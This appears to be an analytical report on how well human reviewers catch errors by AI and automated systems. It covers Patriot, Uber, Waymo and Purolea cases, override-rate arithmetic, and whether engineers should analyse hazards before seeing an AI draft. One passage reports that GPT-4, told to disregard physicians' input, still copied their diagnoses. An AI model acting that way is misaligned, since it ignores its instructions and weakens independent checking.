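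Before the introduction, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the decline. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, and the reasons for their examinations differed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani points out that the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging more than 27 years' experience would lose a skill in three months, and suggests that they may have changed their habits instead. The number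 of advanced adenomas found per examination did not fall. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the result as a signal, from a single non-randomised study, that needs further research.

A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). It followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more in 28.3% of examinations before the AI period and 27.2% after it, a difference that chance could easily explain. Three of the six did better afterwards and three did worse. Among the seven less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but the increase almost disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination.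 The three with the lowest rates at the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

The two results can both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. They also cite a study in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using a detector, which would fit a change of habit. However, the Norwegian trial was a weak test of dependence among experts, because the AI did not raise the experienced doctors' detection rate even during use. The trial also did not count polyps smaller than 5 mm.

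Stein's remedy for skill loss resembles Bainbridge's. Stein recommends that staff carry out selected reviews without AI on a regular schedule, and that the organisation keep the data and traditional tools they need for this. The Polish study suggests that practice alone may not be enough. In the second period, the endoscopists did 648 of their 1,382 examinations, or 47%, without AI, and detection fell in these examinations. If AI caused the fall, working without AI in almost half of their examinations did not prevent it.

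Practice may need to include failures. Stein reports that pilots benefit more from training in which the automation deliberately fails than from warnings that it might, although this training does not remove automation bias. A safety engineer could do the equivalent by building a fault tree without help and then comparing it with an AI draft that has known gaps. But an engineer may work on only two or three hazard analyses a year, whereas an endoscopist can practise on hundreds of patients, so doing even one analysis by hand gives up much of the time the AI was supposed to save.

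## How has human review failed in real use?

Investigators of a real failure have to reconstruct what the reviewer saw and could have done about it. Official documents make this at least partly possible for a missile system, a self-driving test car, a driverless taxi and a small drug manufacturer.

### Patriot missiles over Iraq

Patriot is a US Army system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units fired on two friendly aircraft and killed three crew members. Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the system misclassified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars such as Patriot's own.

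The crews had little time to question these labels, since according to Stein, missile-defence decisions are made in fractions of a minute. They also had little independent evidence to check the labels against. An operator who doubts a temperature alarm can look at the pressure gauge. A Patriot crew's nearest equivalent was an electronic system that identifies friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that this system performed very poorly. Data links to other radars were also weak, which could leave a battery "very much alone".

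Patriot's operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software. The Board accepted that heavy missile attacks would require such a design, but the invasion involved only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles, among some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. Two of the 11 targets that US units fired on were on their own side. That is about one for every 20,000 friendly flights, but 18% of US engagements, because real threats were so rare.

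Training had also narrowed the crews' skills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to keep track of everything in the air had weakened. Hawley adds that crews practised rote drills and that the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions.

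The failure was in checking the classification against other evidence. Hawley calls this automation bias but warns against blaming the operators too much, since they did what they were trained to do. That explanation is plausible, although the Board cautioned that there was often too little data to establish the exact causes. Better identification equipment might have prevented the deaths even with the same crews.

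### The Uber test car

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving software killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's rules required the operator in the driver's seat to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and she could take control at any moment.

The National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the last six seconds from the car's data and a camera facing the operator.

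| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to "bicycle" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and starts a one-second pause before any emergency braking | Looking down |
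| About 1.0 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |

Each time the software changed the classification, it discarded the pedestrian's previous positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had not allowed for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They had added the one-second pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator got no signal when the pause began. By the time the alert sounded, the car was less than 4 metres from the pedestrian.

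An attentive operator would not have needed the alert. When the software first detected the pedestrian, she was about 107 metres away and in clear view. The car was travelling at 44 mph, and police estimated that it could brake at 0.92 g. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react would have covered about 30 metres before braking and 22 metres while braking, and would have stopped about 55 metres short of her.

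The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip, and she spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards it. The NTSB describes such prolonged distraction as a typical effect of complacency about automation. It ruled out fatigue and inexperience. Bainbridge's half-hour limit on visual attention does not explain the distraction either, because the phone was in place before the drive began.

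The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a second person who watched the software and noted unusual events. Uber then gave that job to the driver, with a simpler tablet, so that it could run more cars.

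Uber's software also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes whenever it was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements. The car's own brakes would have prevented a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real result might have been worse. Still, the results suggest that Uber had replaced a good automatic safeguard with a person who was supposed to stay alert.

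### A remote agent's wrong answer

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car with nobody inside stopped in Austin, Texas, for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

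The car had been right to stop, but it started moving again because the agent gave the wrong answer. The agent had decisive authority, since the car waited for the reply and then acted on it. The preliminary findings do not establish what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer or why the answer was wrong. Four human drivers had passed the bus before the agent replied, and another followed the Waymo, but nobody was hurt.

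This is the only Austin incident in which the NTSB has said that remote staff played a part. Waymo vehicles had received at least two dozen citations for passing school buses in the city, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Software alone may explain many of them. Waymo told CBS that none of the events involved a collision and that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers. It also said that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 such violations a year. A fair comparison would need to account for how many school buses each group encountered.

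Waymo had recalled 3,067 vehicles for a software update in December 2025, a month before the agent's mistake. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). A software update alone would not prevent a remote agent from giving a wrong answer.

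### Purolea's unread documents

The case closest to a safety engineer's work is that of Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a small maker of homeopathic drugs in Michigan, which used AI agents to write its product specifications, procedures and master production records. US drug law requires a manufacturer's quality unit to review such documents. The US drug regulator, the FDA, found that the company had not reviewed them (*Purolea Cosmetics Lab*, warning letter, 2 April 2026).

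Inspectors also found that Purolea had sold drugs without first validating its manufacturing process (showing that it reliably makes what it should). The company replied that it did not know about this requirement because the AI agent had never mentioned it. This is an extreme omission error. Purolea's staff did not know enough to notice that something was missing. They had the authority to stop production, and the letter does not suggest that they lacked time.

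The FDA's warning letter to Purolea was the first to cite a drug manufacturer for relying improperly on AI to meet its manufacturing duties, according to DLA Piper's *FDA warning letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026). It was the agency's fourth warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). The case is weak evidence about how well review works, because Purolea did not review the AI-generated documents. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, and the company did not test its finished products for microbes.

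A more careful company could still make a similar mistake. In EHS Today's *When AI Writes the Safety Policy, Who Owns the Mistake?*, Rick Tobin, who runs a safety training business, imagines a manager who asks AI for a procedure to isolate a machine before workers clear a jam. The manager reads every line, tidies the formatting and adds a logo, but doesn't compare the procedure with the machine. Nobody from maintenance reads it, and it omits the compressed air stored in the machine. Tobin's invented example shows how a manager can mistake editing for review.

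### How often do officials depart from the score?

Accident reports cannot show how often review fails, because nobody opens an inquiry when a reviewer corrects a mistake. Records of routine decisions give a broader picture, and they vary greatly.

Some officials almost never question the software's decisions. Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. In a 2019 article for AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation, Jędrzej Niklas reported that clerks questioned fewer than 1 in 100 of the program's decisions. The reasons included lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the program was objective.

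In 2011, Kentucky made risk scores a compulsory part of bail decisions, aiming to release more low-risk defendants before trial. Megan Stevenson found in a 2018 study that the release rate rose only slightly and that judges gradually returned to their earlier habits.

The Polish figure looks damning, but a low override rate alone proves nothing about the quality of review. The rate depends on three quantities:

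override rate = p × c + (1 − p) × f

Here p is the error prevalence, c is the catch rate and f is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrides. Very different combinations can give the same result. Suppose two offices each process 1,000 outputs:

| | Accurate system, careful reviewer | Poor system, inattentive reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 100 |
| Errors caught | 8 | 8 |
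| False overrides | 2 | 2 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Mistakes left | 4 | 94 |

A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell these offices apart. Someone has to check independently whether a sample of the accepted outputs was right. The Polish clerks' explanations suggest that they often deferred to the program for bad reasons, but don't show how many of its decisions were wrong.

A high override rate isn't reassuring either. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray observed London police trials of live facial recognition, in which software compared passers-by with a list of wanted people and officers decided whether to act on each match. The officers rejected 16 of 42 matches (38%). They tried to stop the other 26 people but lost four in the crowd. Even after this screening, 14 of the 22 people they stopped were the wrong person.

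### When call screeners rejected bad scores

A study of a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provides some of the best evidence that people can catch a system's mistakes in real use. The county's software gives each report of possible abuse or neglect a risk score from 1 to 20, and a call screener recommends whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some scores. This allowed Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, in a 2020 paper, to compare what screeners did with correct and incorrect scores.

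Screeners were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval. Their decisions had changed after the county introduced the software, so they had not simply learned to ignore it.

The screeners had advantages that a Patriot crew lacked. They knew what the caller had said, could look up the family's history and had time to think. People had also done their job before the software arrived. These advantages probably helped, but the study did not vary them, so it cannot show which mattered most. The result also does not mean that screeners caught every bad score. It comes from one fault in one county, and a fault that produced more plausible scores might have been harder to notice.

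### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

If reviewers often fail, requiring human review may do harm by making a bad system look acceptable. Green (2022) argues this in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, which surveys 41 policy documents from around the world. Canada, for example, requires federal agencies that use high-risk AI to leave the final decision to a person. Washington State allows agencies to use facial recognition in certain high-impact decisions only with "meaningful human review".

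Green argues that most research shows people cannot reliably do the checking required by policies on human oversight of government algorithms. The policies nevertheless allow a government to adopt an inaccurate or unfair algorithm on the grounds that someone will check it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who checked it.

The Uber case partly supports the point about blame. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. But she had also broken a clear rule against using a phone, so her conviction does not show that she was blamed for failing at a task nobody could have done.

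Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify in writing why it needs an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could then use the algorithm only after public review and approval. An algorithm that violates fundamental rights would be ruled out, whatever the oversight. Green does not want to remove the reviewers and leave the algorithms in charge.

The NTSB reached a similar conclusion about test cars. Arizona had no safety approval process for such tests. The NTSB recommended that the state require companies to submit a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and that a group of experts evaluate the plan before the state grants a permit. Companies would have to show that their operators could do the job, although the public would not get a vote.

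The Allegheny study is the most direct evidence against Green's claim that human oversight is generally ineffective, because its screeners recognised some of the bad scores. But it also supports Green's demand for evidence, because it shows that researchers can measure how people respond to errors in a working system.

Another objection is that Green's standard may keep out useful algorithms. Officials also make mistakes without software, and Green cites evidence that algorithms can predict some outcomes more accurately and consistently than public servants. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined, people with AI did better on average than people alone. An agency with a mediocre reviewer and a good algorithm might serve the public better than it did without the algorithm. The objection is persuasive if someone has measured the algorithm's accuracy, but much weaker otherwise.

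Public approval could also become a formality, especially if the people who approve a long technical justification have no more time to check it than the reviewers they are meant to protect. Green's criticism concerns only a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm produces a decision, so it does not apply to audits or other forms of systemic oversight.

Relins and Birks go further than Green in one respect, recommending that police forces pause operational use of general-purpose AI until an independent national body has gathered adequate evidence that it is safe. A force can put a chatbot to a new use just by writing a prompt, without the accuracy testing that a single-purpose tool goes through.

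### Causes that recur

The organisations often knew about a weakness before the accident. Army tests had shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and that the information never reached crew training. Many exercises had also shown that the identification system performed poorly. In the 11 months before the crash, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. Managers usually watched the footage only after someone had reported a possible violation, so they may have missed many more. Investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked the footage of the operator in Tempe.

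Good performance also made people trust the systems too much. Patriot's apparent success against Iraqi missiles in 1991 encouraged a culture of reacting quickly and not questioning the software. The Uber operator had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that human review exists in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. This fits the Patriot crews well. But the Uber operator had all three and was not watching the road, while Purolea had authority but lacked the necessary knowledge. Giving reviewers more time and the ability to stop the system would address only some of these failures.

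The Army and Uber also relied on people to cover whatever the automation could not handle. Hawley found that Patriot's designers paid little attention to what those tasks were or whether a crew could reasonably do them. Uber made the operator's task harder by removing the second operator, and it left no automatic brake to help if the remaining operator failed. A company would repeat this mistake if it replaced the second engineer on a hazard analysis with an AI draft, then expected the remaining engineer to notice everything the draft left out.

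## Should the engineer analyse the system before seeing the AI's analysis?

An engineer who reads an AI draft first may think about the system in the draft's terms, which makes gaps harder to notice. Siddique calls this narrowing of the reviewer's thinking the "competence shadow" and models it mathematically. He uses the model to compare four ways of dividing a hazard analysis between engineers and an AI, scoring each by the share of real hazards that the final analysis includes.

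### Four arrangements and four losses

In the AI-first arrangement, the AI drafts the analysis and the engineer reads all of it before looking for anything else. Siddique considers this the default in research and practice.

In the independent arrangement, the engineers and the AI analyse the system without seeing each other's work, and a lead analyst merges the results.

In the formatting-only arrangement, engineers do all the safety reasoning, while the AI fills in templates, cross-references standards and tidies the documents.

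In the engineer-first arrangement, the engineer completes an analysis and then asks the AI to look for gaps. Siddique cites a tool by Shentu and Trapp that works roughly this way, suggesting further causes for a fault tree that an engineer is building.

Siddique proposes that reading the draft first causes four losses:

- **Framing.** The draft determines which kinds of hazard seem relevant. If an AI lists collisions and mechanical failures for a care robot, the engineer will easily think of more collisions, but less easily of how a confused resident might behave around the robot.
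- **Attention.** Siddique estimates that checking the listed hazards takes 60% to 70% of the effort, which leaves only 30% to 40% for finding others.
- **Doubt.** An engineer who thinks of a hazard that the AI did not list may decide that it isn't real and drop it.
- **Schedule.** Managers who see the AI finish a draft in minutes may cut the time for the whole analysis, for example from 40 hours to 24.

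Siddique gives each loss a number for the share of the engineer's ability that survives it, and multiplies them:

s = 0.8 (framing) × 0.3 (attention) × 0.7 (doubt) × 0.6 (schedule) ≈ 0.10

The reviewer therefore keeps only about 10% of their usual ability to find a hazard that the AI missed.

### The worked example

Suppose an engineer working alone finds 85% of the hazards (h = 0.85) and the AI finds 65% (a = 0.65). In the AI-first arrangement with k reviewers,

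share found = a + (1 − a) × [1 − (1 − s × h)^k]

With one reviewer, this is 0.65 + 0.35 × 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.68. The reviewer adds 3 percentage points to the AI's draft, and the pair does much worse than the engineer would alone.

In the independent arrangement,

share found = 1 − r × b − (1 − r) × (1 − h)^k × (1 − a)

Here r (0.3) describes how closely the analysts' mistakes are linked, and b (0.4) is the probability of a shared blind spot. Their product is 0.12, so everyone misses 12% of the hazards for the same reason. With three engineers, the result is 1 − 0.12 − 0.7 × 0.15³ × 0.35 = 0.88.

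In the formatting-only arrangement, the risk is that clerical work strays into safety reasoning, as when an AI fills in a blank severity rating. If this happens with probability e = 0.03 and affects a share d = 0.5 of the hazards,

share found = h × (1 − e × d) = 0.85 × 0.985 = 0.84

In the engineer-first arrangement, y is the share of the AI's valid suggestions that the engineer accepts, and v is how far the engineer's list restricts the AI's own search:

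share found = h + (1 − h) × y × (1 − v) × a

With y = 0.7 and v = 0.3, this is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 = 0.90, the highest of the four.

### Problems with the comparison

Siddique acknowledges that the loss values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Raeisdanaei and colleagues likewise left for future work the question of how engineers check the output of their STPA tool.

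AI-first review can do worse than the alternatives even when the losses are smaller than Siddique's. With the same h and a, an AI-first reviewer finds fewer hazards than an engineer alone if they keep less than 67% of their usual ability to find what the AI missed, and fewer than an engineer-first pair if they keep less than 83%. But if they kept all of it, AI-first review would find 95% of the hazards, more than any other arrangement in the example.

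The paper also contains an arithmetic error. It says that the AI-first arrangement matches the engineer alone once the AI finds 74% of the hazards. Its own formula gives

a = h × (1 − s) / (1 − s × h) = 0.85 × 0.899 / 0.914 = 0.84

If the AI found 74% of the hazards, the pair would find only 0.74 + 0.26 × 0.086 = 76%, well short of 85%. The correct threshold makes showing the AI's analysis first look worse, because the AI would have to be almost as good as the engineer.

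A more serious problem is that the independent arrangement uses three engineers, while the AI-first figure and the baseline use one. With three reviewers, AI-first rises to 0.73. With one engineer, the independent arrangement falls to 0.84, slightly below the 0.85 for the engineer alone. That is impossible if the lead keeps everything, because adding the AI's list to the engineer's cannot remove a hazard. The contradiction arises because Siddique applies the 12% blind spot to the independent arrangement and to nothing else. Using one engineer and the same blind spot throughout changes the order:

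| | Siddique's figure | One engineer, same blind spot in every row |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer alone | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| AI first | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Independent | 0.88 (three engineers) | 0.84 |
| Formatting only | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Engineer first | 0.90 | 0.81 |

The independent arrangement now does better than engineer-first, but in Siddique's version the AI adds almost nothing to it. By the same formula, three engineers would find 87.8% of the hazards without the AI and 87.9% with it.

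Two formulas also omit the schedule loss. Siddique's definitions apply time pressure to the engineer's own analysis in the engineer-first arrangement, but the formula leaves it out. If managers cut the time to 60% there too, the engineer's share drops to 0.51 and the pair's to 0.67, just below the AI-first pair's. The formula for the independent arrangement leaves it out as well, but Siddique expects a milder cut there, which would hardly change the result for three engineers.

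The drop to 0.67 is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that an engineer with 60% of the time finds 60% as many hazards. People tend to find the obvious ones early. If the engineer instead finds the same fraction of the remaining hazards each hour, they find 1 − 0.15^0.6 = 68% of all hazards in 60% of the time. Engineer-first then reaches 0.78, compared with 0.71 for AI-first under the same assumption. So engineer-first probably keeps some advantage on a short schedule, but much of the gap in Siddique's example comes from giving the engineer more time.

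Finally, the model leaves out false hazards. An AI that listed every conceivable failure would score perfectly, but the HAZOP gradings showed that most of a generated worksheet can be invalid. A reviewer who has to delete most of a draft will sometimes delete a real hazard, which the AI-first formula assumes never happens. The independent formula assumes a perfect merge, but in practice the lead can see which hazards only the engineers listed and may start to doubt them.

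### Experiments with lists

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment that resembles reviewing a hazard list. They planted defects in small programs and asked 29 developers to write down everything wrong with the code. Some reviews started from scratch, and others started from a ChatGPT review, which contained 42% of the planted defects on average.

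The final reviews contained a median of 50% of the planted defects, whether developers reviewed the code manually or started from ChatGPT's review. Developers who started from ChatGPT's review kept 89% of the issues it listed and mostly stayed near the lines it cited. Together, the 24 manual reviews commented on 484 different lines of code, compared with 371 for the 24 that started from ChatGPT's.

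As a rough estimate, developers who searched as well as usual would have found about half of the 58% of defects that ChatGPT missed, for a total of about 71%. The developers added only about 8 percentage points, which suggests that they kept a little under 30% of their usual ability. That is better than Siddique's 10% but far below the 67% needed in the worked example. The estimate mixes an average with a median, and the defects that ChatGPT missed may have been harder for people too, so the true loss of ability could be smaller.

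Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the developer has submitted their own, but they did not test this.

*Timing Matters* (Qin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) varied when 60 people could use GPT-4 while listing arguments for a health claim, such as that daytime sleepiness raises the risk of certain illnesses. People who had GPT-4 from the start submitted 3.9 ideas on average, while those who first had to think of three by themselves submitted 5.6. The first group's lists also overlapped more with GPT-4's suggestions.

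The difference in the number of ideas was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.063), and the experiment's rules may explain part of it. The people who worked alone first already had three ideas when they were given GPT-4, whereas the others could use it to reach the minimum of three and then stop. Participants were also told not to worry about whether their ideas were true. The experiment is therefore some evidence that seeing an AI's list early narrows people's thinking, but it cannot show that seeing the list later helps them find more valid hazards.

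### Experiments with diagnoses

Medical experiments have produced conflicting results about which order is better. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 American physicians written cases and a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who answered first and revised after seeing it scored 82%, and the average without AI was 75%. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6). But the AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

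Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, also found higher accuracy when people saw the AI's advice before making their own judgement. They tested 12 radiologists reading knee scans and 44 people reading heart traces, using simulated AI advice that was right 80% of the time for the scans and 70% for the traces. In *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, by contrast, physicians were most accurate when they made an initial diagnosis before seeing the advice. They processed the clinical information more thoroughly and were better at telling good advice from bad.

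Some of the disagreement may come from how good the advice was. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Overall accuracy was 91% when they saw the AI's findings immediately and 90% when they judged first. On the findings that experts were least likely to dispute, the order mattered in opposite directions:

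| | AI shown immediately | Radiologist judged first |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

Seeing the AI's answer early makes people follow it more, which helps if the AI is usually right. In Everett and colleagues' trial, GPT-4 alone scored 87%, so physicians who would have scored 75% without it had good reason to follow its answers.

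Experiments with teams fit this explanation, and they are relevant because engineers usually do a HAZOP as a group. In *Timing of Algorithmic Advice*, teams made better predictions when they received an algorithm's advice early. When the algorithm was poor, early advice made their predictions worse. It also reduced their efforts to understand the problem together. *It Depends on the Timing* reports that teams made better product decisions when a chatbot shared critical information in the first half of their discussion. Getting useful facts late handicaps a discussion, so an engineer who works before seeing the AI's analysis should still have all the drawings and incident records.

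Deferring to a good AI can give a physician the right diagnosis, but it is much less useful for finding hazards that the AI has missed. The experiments with lists are therefore probably a better guide to hazard analysis than the diagnostic experiments, although there are only two of them here and neither involved safety engineers. They support having the engineer look for hazards before seeing the AI's analysis. The diagnostic experiments suggest that working first may not help with narrower judgments, such as risk ratings, if the AI is more accurate than the engineer.

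One X-ray result suggests that framing may have less effect when the stakes are high. When the AI flagged a finding that was not critical, radiologists agreed in 76% of cases if they saw the flag immediately and 65% if they judged first. For critical findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that the radiologists may have put more effort into critical findings. But the researchers made this comparison only after seeing the results, and extra effort on a listed finding would not necessarily help someone think of an unlisted one.

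### Problems with going second

Letting the engineer go first creates a different risk because the AI may copy the engineer. Everett and colleagues examined a sample of 58 cases. The AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it received the physician's answers along with the case, compared with 3% when it went first. The researchers had told it to disregard the physician's input. An AI that receives the engineer's fault tree for the water tank might likewise add detail to the relief-valve branch and never mention the maintenance worker.

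The simplest way to avoid this is to run the AI on the system description alone, save its list and open it only after the engineer has finished. This is the independent arrangement with one engineer, and it takes hardly any more work than engineer-first. It also preserves the differences between the two lists. According to Science of Intelligence's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, combining diagnoses from people and AI models worked best because the two make different mistakes. The lists will still share some gaps if both are based on a description that leaves out the maintenance worker.

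An engineer who analyses the system first may also refuse to change anything after seeing the AI's analysis. The radiologists who judged first revised only 5% of the findings on which they and the AI disagreed. If engineers who worked first accepted 5% of the AI's valid suggestions instead of Siddique's 70%, they would find 85.3% of the hazards, barely more than they would find alone. *The Devil's Advocate*, which describes an experiment with 30 specialists in rehabilitation medicine, argues that advice given after experts have reached a judgement can feel like a challenge to their authority, especially for senior staff.

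The physicians in Everett and colleagues' study were more willing than the radiologists to revise their answers. After they saw the AI's opinion, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. The physicians' AI gave reasons and commented on each diagnosis, whereas the radiologists saw only a flag and a confidence score. Engineers may also find it easier to add a hazard to a list than doctors find it to reverse a diagnosis, because the engineers don't have to admit that an existing entry was wrong.

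### Is a separate analysis worth the time?

In the diagnostic experiments, judging each case before seeing the AI's answer added little time. The radiologists averaged about 190 seconds per image in both orders. In Everett and colleagues' study, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they went first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that could be due to chance. But the radiologists and physicians had to examine each case anyway, whereas in a hazard analysis the AI saves time mainly by writing the first version. An engineer who starts from scratch loses much of that saving.

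Siddique's example illustrates the trade-off between time and hazards found. Suppose a system has 100 real hazards, and an engineer needs 40 hours to analyse it alone or 24 hours to review an AI draft. By Siddique's figures, an engineer who analyses the system first would find 90 hazards, while one who starts from the AI draft would find 68. The engineer would therefore find 22 more hazards in the extra 16 hours, or one about every 45 minutes. Even if the true gain were only two hazards, spending eight hours on each would be reasonable if one of them could kill someone.

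Additional engineers are harder to justify by the same arithmetic. Going from one engineer to three in the independent arrangement raises the share of hazards found from 84% to 88%, which is about four more hazards for 80 more hours, plus the time to merge the lists. The model may understate the benefit of extra engineers, however, because it assumes they all have the same ability and leaves out the different backgrounds that might lead one of them to spot something unusual.

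An AI draft may also save less time than it appears to. Tufano and colleagues gave some developers a code review that correctly listed every planted defect and told them that software had written it. These developers kept nearly all of the review but took about as long as those who started without one, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code.

A quicker compromise is for the engineer to do only the hazard search unaided. For the water tank, the engineer could spend a morning applying guide words to the diagram and writing one line per hazard, without ratings or formatting. They could then compare that list with the AI's and let the AI prepare the tables. Siddique similarly recommends choosing an arrangement for each activity instead of one for the whole project. Searching unaided also gives the engineer some of the practice they would miss by only reviewing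 drafts.

If the tank is the twentieth of the same design, the engineer can compare the AI's draft with nineteen earlier analyses, so reading the draft first may be good enough. For a new design, or one that could kill people, the engineer should write their own list before reading the draft.

If engineers see the AI's analysis first, teams can at least ask them to add to it. The STPA tool in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* is instructed to tell the engineer that it may have missed hazards in particular areas and to ask for more scenarios. This takes only a few minutes, but the AI chooses the areas, so the engineer may still search only those.

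## Which decisions should be sent to a person?

A typical US nuclear plant logs 10,000 or more problems a year, from cracked pavements to faults that could make the plant unsafe, according to NEI's *CAP Intelligent Advisor*. A team from several disciplines screens the entries. Idaho National Laboratory's *MIRACLE* software predicts whether an entry describes a "condition adverse to quality", which the plant must correct, and attaches a confidence score. A plant could use these scores to choose which outputs go to a person, which is called routing.

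An organisation can have people review every output, only those below a confidence threshold, or a random sample. It can also have two people review each of the decisions where a mistake would do the most harm.

### Comparing the rules on 10,000 decisions

Suppose software makes 10,000 yes-or-no decisions, 8,000 with 99% confidence and 2,000 with 70% confidence, and both figures are accurate. People working alone are right 85% of the time. If the software decides everything, it makes 80 errors in the confident group and 600 in the uncertain group, or 680 in total. If people decide the uncertain cases, they make 300 errors there, and the total falls to 380.

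| Rule | Errors if the confident group is 99% accurate | Errors if it is really 96% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Software decides everything | 680 | 920 |
| People decide everything, working alone | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| People decide a random 2,000 | 844 | 1,036 |
| People decide the uncertain 2,000 | 380 | 620 |

Sending reviewers a random 2,000 cases is worse than sending them none, because four-fifths of those cases come from the confident group, where the software is more accurate than the reviewers. Letting reviewers see the software's answers would help, but a reviewer who overrode 1% of the 7,920 correct decisions in the confident group would add 79 errors, almost as many as the 80 the software made there.

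The figure of 85% also needs checking, since cases that are hard for the software may be hard for people too. If people were right in only 75% of the uncertain cases, the total would be 580 errors. If they were right in fewer than 70%, sending them those cases would increase the number of errors.

A random sample is more useful for measuring errors than for correcting them. If the confident group is really 96% accurate, 320 errors go unseen and the total is 620, not the 380 the organisation believes. An audit of 400 randomly chosen confident cases would then find about 16 errors instead of the expected 4. If the organisation investigates whenever an audit finds nine or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 2% of audits when the group is as accurate as believed, and will miss a problem of this size in about 2% of audits when there is one.

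This assumes that the auditor finds every error in the sample. An auditor who worked alone and was right 85% of the time would get about 60 of the 400 cases wrong, which would make the 16 real errors hard to identify. An auditor who looked at the software's answers and caught only 39% of the errors, like the programmers in the earlier experiment, would find about 6 of the 16, close to the expected 4. An audit therefore needs better evidence than ordinary review provides, such as an inspection of the equipment.

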